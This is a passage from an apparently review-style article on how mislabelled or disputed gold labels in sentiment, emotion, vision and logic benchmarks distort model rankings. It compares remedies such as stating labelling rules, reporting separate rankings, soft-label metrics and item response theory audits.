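More recent work has re-examined emotion datasets, where the labels are finer than positive and negative. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) had four people relabel 200 lines of dialogue from each of four test sets. Counting the original label as a fifth, they found average pairwise kappas between 0.14 and 0.43, and at least four of the five labels matched in only 35% of cases. They then counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any of the five labels. The table compares this accuracy with the original score, an F1 average weighted by class size.

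| Model | MELD: original / any label | EmoryNLP: original / any label | DailyDialog: original / any label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.36 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.91 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.53 / 0.91 | 0.39 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.97 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.61 / 0.86 | 0.37 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.56 / 0.89 | 0.32 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.88 |

On MELD, which uses scenes from the television series *Friends*, Llama falls from first to last of these four models and Qwen rises from last to first. This can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the original scores cover the entire test set, the new ones cover only a sample, and the metric also changed. Qwen's original F1 for joy on MELD was exactly zero, while the other models scored 0.54 to 0.60. A fault in extracting Qwen's answers could explain both that zero and its last place. On EmoryNLP and DailyDialog, Qwen led under both scorings,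 though the order of the models below it changed.

Accepting any annotator's label also rewards safe answers. A model that predicts "neutral" whenever it is unsure is marked correct if just one of five annotators chose that label. On MELD, 83% of the answers the models converged on were neutral or positive emotions.

*EmoS* (2026) would allow a cleaner test. It includes a relabelled part of MELD that lists the original and corrected emotions side by side, with the reason for each change, so anyone with a model's saved answers could score them against both sets of labels. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026) tested its new image labels by showing people 120 images on which the old and new labels differed. They preferred the new label 56.6% of the time and the old one 29.5% of the time. This supports the correction overall, but the comparison did not rank any models.

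### When F1 reorders the models

Correcting the labels also changed the ranking on POPE, which tests whether models that read images can tell if a named object is in a photograph. Its gold labels come from an older image collection. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check all 500 images, correct the wrong answers and remove the unclear ones. Among the old "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% unclear, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% among the "no" labels. Neuhaus and Hein scored 17 models on both versions. Scores for five of them follow, in per cent, averaged over POPE's three variants.

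| Model | Old share of "yes" answers | F1, old (rank) | F1, new (rank) | Recall, old / new | Precision, old / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0 | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) | 93.5 / 99.0 | 87.1 / 84.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2 | 89.3 (7) | 89.8 (16) | 91.2 / 96.1 | 87.7 / 84.4 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0 | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) | 86.3 / 95.3 | 93.9 / 93.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7 | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) | 83.1 / 93.4 | 95.2 / 94.9 |
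| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2 | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) | 79.7 / 90.1 | 96.8 / 96.0 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for two identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Calculated from the full tables for all 17 models, the correlation between the old and new orders is about 0.97 on recall and 0.99 on precision, but 0.00 on F1, POPE's main measure.

Correcting the labels removed many false "yes" answers from the gold set. Models that answer "yes" less often had lost recall for correctly answering "no" about absent objects, so their recall rose most. InternVL2.5-78B gained 10 points of recall, while InternVL2.5-26B, which answers "yes" more readily, gained 5.5 and lost more precision. These shifts were too small to reorder the models on recall or precision alone, but they changed the F1 ranking because F1 combines the two and all 17 models had started within 4.4 points of each other.

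A sentiment benchmark scored by F1 could behave the same way. If a correction changed the label on reported defeats from negative to neutral, models that predict negative sparingly would gain recall on the negative class, and models that predict it freely would lose precision.

The size of the effect varies among corrected benchmarks. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examines systems that turn questions into database queries, and finds that their rankings on the same sample of questions before and after correction were only weakly correlated. The choice of sample did not cause the change, because the ranking on the uncorrected sample closely matched the ranking on the full uncorrected set.

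By contrast, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that corrections on a difficult image benchmark changed rankings less than accuracy. On a sample of 598 images, the best model's accuracy rose by 10.5 points when the class that two model judges agreed on also counted as correct. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.90, which means that, ignoring ties, about 19 of every 20 pairs of models kept their order.

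### Whether correction with models favours similar models

Neuhaus and Hein relied on human judgement for every label, and Xiao and colleagues barred their annotators from using language models. Most other corrections start by using a model to pick out suspect labels. Chong and colleagues warn against using their own method to clean a benchmark used to compare different families of models, because the result may favour the models most like the one used for the cleaning.

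*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports a check of 46 texts on which GPT-4o or o3-mini disagreed with the annotators. Many of the annotators' labels were wrong, and counting the models' answers on those texts as correct would raise the accuracy of GPT-4o to 91% and of o3-mini to 87.5%. The study calls these higher figures premature, because nobody had checked the texts on which the models agreed with the annotators. Some of those labels may be wrong too, and correcting them would lower the scores.

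Such a one-sided check can reverse a ranking. Suppose a two-class test of 1,000 texts contains 40 wrong labels, and models A and B disagree on all 40. A is right on 20 and B on the other 20, so correcting all 40 labels leaves the gap between the models unchanged. If reviewers look only at texts where A disagreed with the gold label, they correct only the 20 that A got right. A gains 20 correct answers and B loses 20, which raises A's accuracy by 4 percentage points relative to B's.

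The ImageNet result of Northcutt and colleagues could contain a milder form of this bias. They found the suspect pictures with a ResNet-50 and changed a label only when most workers accepted the model's alternative. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 ranked first and second on the corrected pictures. The bias might explain part of NASNet's fall, but it cannot explain why ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50, since the new labels came from ResNet-50.

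*Hard or Mislabeled?* compares the accuracy of 22 image-text models on the difficult benchmark with the accuracy predicted from their results on ordinary images. As a group, the models scored 3.7 points below the prediction with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with the corrected labels. On the half of the benchmark that people had corrected, the shortfall shrank from 12.5 points to 8.4 but did not disappear. Model judges had supplied the other corrections, choosing from classes that an image-text model had helped to propose. The group exceeded the prediction only when these model-made corrections were included, so they may have favoured image-text models. The two halves contain different images, however, so the results do not prove this.

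Having people approve the changes does not remove the risk if they see the model's answer first. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama, and they adopted so many that the mix of labels changed significantly. The models' scores also rose significantly when these labels were used as the gold standard. In Northcutt and colleagues' check, workers saw the gold label beside the model's alternative, which should have reduced the model's influence.

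Evidence that a model gains from its own labels in sentiment analysis is thinner. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had two experts label a German test set of 924 sentences from restaurant reviews. They compared training examples labelled by crowdworkers, students, an expert and the language model Gemma. On the harder of two tasks, which included finding the phrase that each opinion was about, Gemma scored 65.6 with examples it had labelled itself and 63.4 with the expert's. The three other methods scored 3.4 to 5.2 points lower with Gemma's labels than with the expert's. The researchers suggest that Gemma benefited because the same model had labelled the examples, but on the easier task it did worst with its own labels. Because people labelled the test set, the experiment is also better evidence about a model learning from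 itself than about a biased test.

A better design lets models choose what to review and leaves the decisions to people. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) used this design to correct a test in which models identify the meaning of a word in context. A panel of models picked out suspicious items, and three lexicographers reviewed them independently. Two of the three had to agree on a change, and the process altered 211 labels and removed 56 items. The best model then scored 95.6%, and paired tests found no significant difference among the three leading model families.

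Philippov and colleagues also had leading models relabel a training collection. Older systems retrained on it improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. This suggests that most of the new labels were improvements and did not just reflect the relabelling models' biases.

Human reviewers see only the items that the models flag. If every model on the panel labels reported defeats negative, none will flag "England lost to France" when its gold label is also negative, and the lexicographers or annotators will never see it. Checking a random sample of the unflagged texts, as Northcutt and colleagues' experts did for ImageNet, would show how many such labels the panel had missed.

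## Ways to score models when the labels are disputed

Correcting a gold label helps when a text has one right label and the recorded label is wrong. "England lost to France" has no right label until the benchmark's makers choose a rule for labeling it. They can give every model the rule, show how much the ranking of models depends on it, or remove such sentences from the test.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

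The simplest remedy is to put the annotators' rule in the prompt, such as "A result reported without comment is neutral." A model that then labels "England lost to France" negative has broken a stated rule instead of guessing a different one. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) advises researchers to give models and human coders the same material: a definition of each category, example texts, and instructions for ambiguous cases.

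Models do not always follow a written rule. In the swapped-definition test by Mishra and colleagues, Mistral-7B's answers matched the original labels more often than the supplied definitions, and on two of the three datasets most answers matched neither. Labelled examples had more influence. Changing only the labels on the examples in the prompt shifted the models' answers towards the new labels, and examples that matched the swapped definitions made the models follow those definitions far more often. A benchmark that treats defeats as neutral should therefore include a few defeats labelled neutral in the prompt, along with the rule.

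A tester can check whether a model follows the labeling rule in its prompt by running the bare results twice, under opposite rules. The model should label "England lost to France" neutral in one run and negative in the other. If it gives the same label both times, it is using its own default.

However, *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* warns that a prompt developed on one model can give different results on another, so a leaderboard with a single prompt partly ranks models by how well the prompt fits them. A trained classifier such as NepBERTa takes no prompt, so testers can't give it the rule that way. Testers also can't state a rule that the benchmark's makers never published. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated published studies, most of which had not released their codebooks, so it had to reconstruct the missing ones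 from the articles, with GPT-5.5 as a drafting aid. A rule for match results reconstructed in this way would be a guess at what the annotators did.

### Two gold sets and two rankings

A benchmark can also publish one gold set for each rule and rank the models on each set. In the invented test with 100 bare results, model A would lead one ranking and model B the other. Readers can then use the ranking that fits their task. The makers need to relabel only the texts on which the rules differ, and they can reuse the models' saved answers.

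At least one dataset already has two sets of labels. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses QueerReclaimLex, a collection of sentences containing slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed. Each sentence has one harm label for an author who belongs to the group and another for an author who does not. Sports sentences could be labeled the same way, according to the team the writer supports. "England lost to France" would be negative from an England supporter and positive from a France supporter.

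The clearest example of side-by-side reporting comes from a different task, turning English sentences into logical formulas. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers checked samples from two standard test sets. They found that about 42% of the reference formulas in each sample were wrong, and they marked the sentences that allow more than one reading. The table gives three models' accuracy in per cent, first on the original formulas, then on the corrected ones.

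| Test sentences | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, all 275 | 50.9 / 74.2 | 47.5 / 58.5 | 48.4 / 61.5 |
| FOLIO, 226 unambiguous | 59.7 / 82.7 | 55.2 / 65.0 | 57.1 / 69.0 |
| MALLS, all 100 | 66.0 / 86.0 | 52.1 / 68.0 | 49.0 / 68.0 |
| MALLS, 49 unambiguous | 61.2 / 93.9 | 53.3 / 65.3 | 40.8 / 65.3 |

Gemma comes first in every comparison, so the disputed labels don't affect which of the three models is best. Second place is less certain. On the unambiguous MALLS sentences, Qwen leads GPT-4o mini by 12.5 points (only about six sentences) with the original formulas, and the two tie with the corrected ones. Brunello and colleagues also gave the models a corrected vocabulary for writing the formulas, so the labels were not the only change.

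The problem with this remedy is that it can produce many rankings. A guideline that leaves open how to label prayers, sarcasm and praise mixed with blame, as well as sports results, has four undecided rules. With two options for each, there are 16 possible gold sets, each with its own ranking. Changing only one rule at a time reduces the number to five, the original and one variant for each rule. A company could still quote only the ranking in which its model does best.

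### Scores by level of agreement

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues found that their classifier did much worse on tweets that split the annotators, and they recommend that researchers report scores separately for each level of agreement. Suppose two models differ by ten points on texts that split the annotators 3–2 and score the same on all others. If the 3–2 texts make up 28% of the test, as they do in the McGill data, the leaderboard shows a gap of 2.8 points. Readers would need the separate scores to see that the whole gap comes from texts on which people disagree.

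If three annotators label "England lost to France" negative and two label it neutral, it goes into the 3–2 group, where a model that answers "neutral" is marked wrong. If all five label it by counting positive and negative words, they will all choose negative, and it will be grouped with the easy texts even though another guideline would make it neutral. Agreement shows whether the annotators applied the same rule, but not whether the benchmark's makers intended that rule.

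The groups are also small and unreliable. In a test of 1,000 texts with the McGill proportions, a score of around 60% on the 280 texts with a 3–2 split has a margin of error of about six points either way. With only three annotators, a sentence on which opinion is equally divided gets a unanimous vote one time in four. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues want at least five annotators for this reason, and think that more may be necessary.

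For match results, breaking scores down by sentence type would be more useful than breaking them down by annotator agreement. Annotators may split 3–2 because of slips, sarcasm or conflicts between rules, so a score for that group mixes different problems. A separate score for sentences that only report a result would show whether two models treat those sentences differently.

### Scoring against soft labels

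The remedies so far still compare a model's answer with a single gold label. Soft labels let a benchmark compare the model's probabilities with the annotators' votes instead. The usual measure of the distance was long cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ (share of annotators who chose the label) × ln(model's probability for the label)

The sum runs over all the labels, and a lower score is better. Suppose 60% of annotators call "England lost to France" negative and 40% call it neutral. Model A is nearly sure that the sentence is negative, and model B is undecided.

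| | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Majority label | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | negative | | | |
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | right | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | wrong | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

For A, the cross-entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.90 + 0.4 × ln 0.08) = 0.06 + 1.01 = 1.07. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, because A gives only 8% to a label that 40% of annotators chose. B scores better than A on all three distances, although A scores better under majority vote.

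Cross-entropy has two drawbacks. If A had given neutral a probability of zero, its penalty on this sentence would have been infinite, and so would its average over the whole test. The best possible score also depends on how much the annotators disagree. It is zero for a unanimous sentence but 0.67 for this one, so models get worse averages on benchmarks with more disputed texts.

The second edition of Learning with Disagreements, a series of contests on predicting how annotators vote, ranked entries mainly by cross-entropy (*SemEval-2023 Task 11*, 2023). Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues dropped cross-entropy from the third edition, citing 2024 research that had found it counterintuitive on two-class tasks (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). They used the Manhattan and Wasserstein distances instead, which *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, briefly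 explains. The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which for A is 0.30 + 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.64. The Wasserstein distance is based on moving probability between labels to turn one distribution into the other. Each amount moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves, and the distance is the smallest possible total.

The Wasserstein distance suits labels that have an order. If every annotator calls a sentence negative, a model that puts 30% on neutral and the rest on negative has a Manhattan distance of 0.6, and so does a model that puts the 30% on positive instead. The Wasserstein distance is 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, because neutral is one step from negative and positive is two.

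Many models return a single label without probabilities. A model that answers "negative" to the example has a Manhattan distance of 0.8, and a model that answers "neutral" has 1.2. For these models, the distance is always twice the share of annotators who chose a different label, so soft scoring amounts to average accuracy against individual annotators. It still gives partial credit for a minority label, since "neutral" gets 0.4 of a point instead of zero.

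The 2025 contest also had a task in which systems predicted each annotator's own label. This suits disputes over labeling rules well, since a system could learn that one annotator counts words and another looks for an opinion. But it requires earlier labels from the same people, and users of a general leaderboard don't have such labels from their own readers.

The main objection to soft labels is that they depend on whom the researchers recruited, so a different panel can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a French panel splits 20% negative, 40% neutral and 40% positive on the same sentence, and model C gives those labels probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. Model B is closer to the first panel's votes, with a Manhattan distance of 0.30 against 0.80 for C, but C is closer to the French panel's votes, with 0.20 against 0.70 for B.

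That example is invented, but annotators' backgrounds do affect real labels. Äyräväinen and colleagues cite earlier work in which average sentiment scores for the same texts differed by the annotators' age, gender and ethnicity. To address this, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) uses a sample that represents the US population and publishes the annotators' backgrounds. *Whose truth is it anyway*, based on a preregistered experiment in the Netherlands and a replication in the United States, argues that researchers often confuse bias in the sample of annotators with valid disagreement. For match results, a representative sample isn't enough, and a benchmark's makers would also have to ask which team, if any, each annotator supports.

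Soft labels need many annotators too. If 60% of all possible annotators would choose negative, the share who choose it in a panel of five is typically off by about 22 percentage points. In a panel of 53, the size of each AmbiSent group, the share is typically off by about 7 points.

### Removing bad items

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) set out to build "platinum benchmarks", tests on which a perfect model would score 100%. They gave several leading models questions from fifteen popular benchmarks of mathematics, logic, reading, common sense and image understanding, then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. If the question was sound but the benchmark's answer was wrong, they corrected the answer. They removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked information or had several plausible answers.

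On the fourteen benchmarks without images, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected only 26 answers. The table shows four of the fourteen.

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Corrected | Models' errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| Winograd (common sense) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

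On eight of the fourteen benchmarks, faulty questions and answers caused more than half of the models' apparent errors. After the clean-up, almost every model still made some real mistakes that the faulty items had hidden. Vendrow and colleagues note that these figures are a minimum, because nobody inspected a question if all the models agreed with its given answer.

This procedure would keep "England lost to France" if every model matched the sentence's gold label. If any model did not, a reviewer would probably remove the sentence as ambiguous. Either way, the test could no longer show how models treat defeats.

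Removing ambiguous items makes sense for school mathematics, where an ambiguous question is a drafting mistake. Sentiment classifiers have to handle ambiguous texts, and discarding those texts inflates scores, as the McGill tweets showed. Training on disputed tweets did no harm in that experiment. The classifier scored 0.803 on unanimous tweets after training on tweets at every level of agreement, and 0.793 after training on unanimous tweets alone. A reasonable compromise is to delete texts that nobody could label, such as fragments, and to keep disputed but readable texts in a separate section with its own score.

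### Finding bad labels from the pattern of models' answers

Vendrow and colleagues had to inspect every question that any model missed. Land and Bikel narrowed the search with item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together. Their 2026 audit covered 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, none of them on sentiment. In four, the task is to pick which of several answers people should prefer, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics.

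For each item, the method fits a curve for the probability that a model of ability θ matches the gold label:

probability = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how steep the curve is. The floor c is the probability for very weak models, and the ceiling d is the probability for very strong ones. On a sound item, stronger models do better and the curve rises towards 1. On a mislabelled one, stronger models increasingly reject the gold label, and the curve falls. The audit used this difference as follows:

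1. Record which models matched the gold label on which items. Set aside the 1,685 items on which all the models that generate text gave the same answer, and 137 with a tied or invalid most common answer.
2. Estimate each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which success broadly follows the models' overall order.
3. Keep those abilities fixed and fit every remaining item twice, once with the ceiling d set to 1 and once with d set to 0.
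4. Flag the item if the falling curve fits the answers better than the rising one, and rank the flagged items by how much better it fits.

This flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled. In one mislabelled item, the gold answer to a question about business etiquette in Japan was that custom expects women to lead meetings. Other flagged labels came from mechanical rules used to build the test or were errors copied from older datasets.

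These percentages depend on the judgement of GPT-5.4, which Land and Bikel used to decide which labels were wrong by weighing the opinions of several strong models. The method looks for labels that strong models reject too, so the two are likely to agree. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspects, but this can't rule out a bias that all strong models share. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a queue for human review and do not relabel them automatically. The method also needs a large pool of models. Excluding subjective items, 98% of the top 100 suspects were mislabelled with all 114 models, 85% with 15, and 71% with 7.

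Suppose the gold label for "England lost to France" is negative. If weaker models match it because they react to "lost", while stronger ones predict "neutral", the curve falls and the method flags the sentence, even though the disagreement comes from different labeling rules and not a mistake. If strong and weak models split in the same proportions, the curve is flat, both fits are about equally good, and the sentence scores near zero. If all the models predict "negative", the method drops the sentence at the first step.

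### Letting a language model repair the labels

Chochlakis and colleagues tried to separate unreasonable labels from unpopular ones. In their method, Label-in-a-Haystack, they put the text and its existing label into the prompt among other labelled examples, then have the model label the same text without telling it to copy. The model usually repeats the label it was shown. If it gives a different one, the researchers take that as a sign that the original is implausible and use the new label instead.

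A model shown "England lost to France" with the label "negative" would probably repeat that label, and it would probably repeat "neutral" if shown that instead. The method should count neither label as an error, but it should catch a mistake such as "positive".

The researchers tested it on emotion and moral judgements, not on ordinary sentiment. Six student colleagues compared GPT-4o's replacement labels with the originals and preferred the replacements in 31 of 39 cases on emotional tweets and 25 of 26 on Reddit comments. They preferred GPT-4's ordinary answers, produced without access to the original label, in only 28 of 60 comparisons. The students were all men aged 20 to 28, so the same worry about recruitment applies.

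The evidence from training classifiers is weaker. A classifier trained and tested on repaired labels scored 0.653 on the Reddit comments, against 0.652 with the original labels, and 0.692 against 0.689 on the tweets. When the researchers repaired only the training labels, the scores fell to 0.642 and 0.680. The tiny gains appeared only when the model had also changed the test labels, so the repair may have made the training and test labels consistent with each other without making either more accurate.

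A model used to repair labels may also favour one perspective. On QueerReclaimLex, the models reproduced labels that assume an author outside the group noticeably better than labels that assume an author within it. Chochlakis and colleagues stress that the model is "not an oracle" and suggest returning a label the model rejects to the annotator who gave it.

That safeguard works only if the annotator decides without seeing the model's answer. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels that people chose on their own and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when its suggestions were already highlighted on the screen. If a model labels every defeat negative, this kind of review could carry that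 pattern into the gold labels and raise the agreement figure as well.

### A checklist for reading a sentiment leaderboard

- Rule stated: look in the guideline for a sentence on reported wins and losses, and check that the models' prompt includes it. If neither mentions results, the makers left the choice to the annotators.
- Annotators per item: prefer five or more, and individual votes to a bare majority label. The documentation should say who the annotators were.
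- Agreement: look for alpha on all the texts, before the makers discarded any and before annotators saw a model's suggestions. Check how many texts the makers dropped.
- Intervals on gaps: look for an interval on the difference between two models tested on the same texts. With accuracies of around 90%, a lead of two points can need more than 1,500 texts even if every label is right.
- Share of perspective-dependent items: read 200 texts chosen at random and count the sentences that are good news for one side and bad news for the other. If there are none, the share is probably below 1.5%. That is low enough to ignore when the leader is five points ahead, but not when it is half a point ahead.
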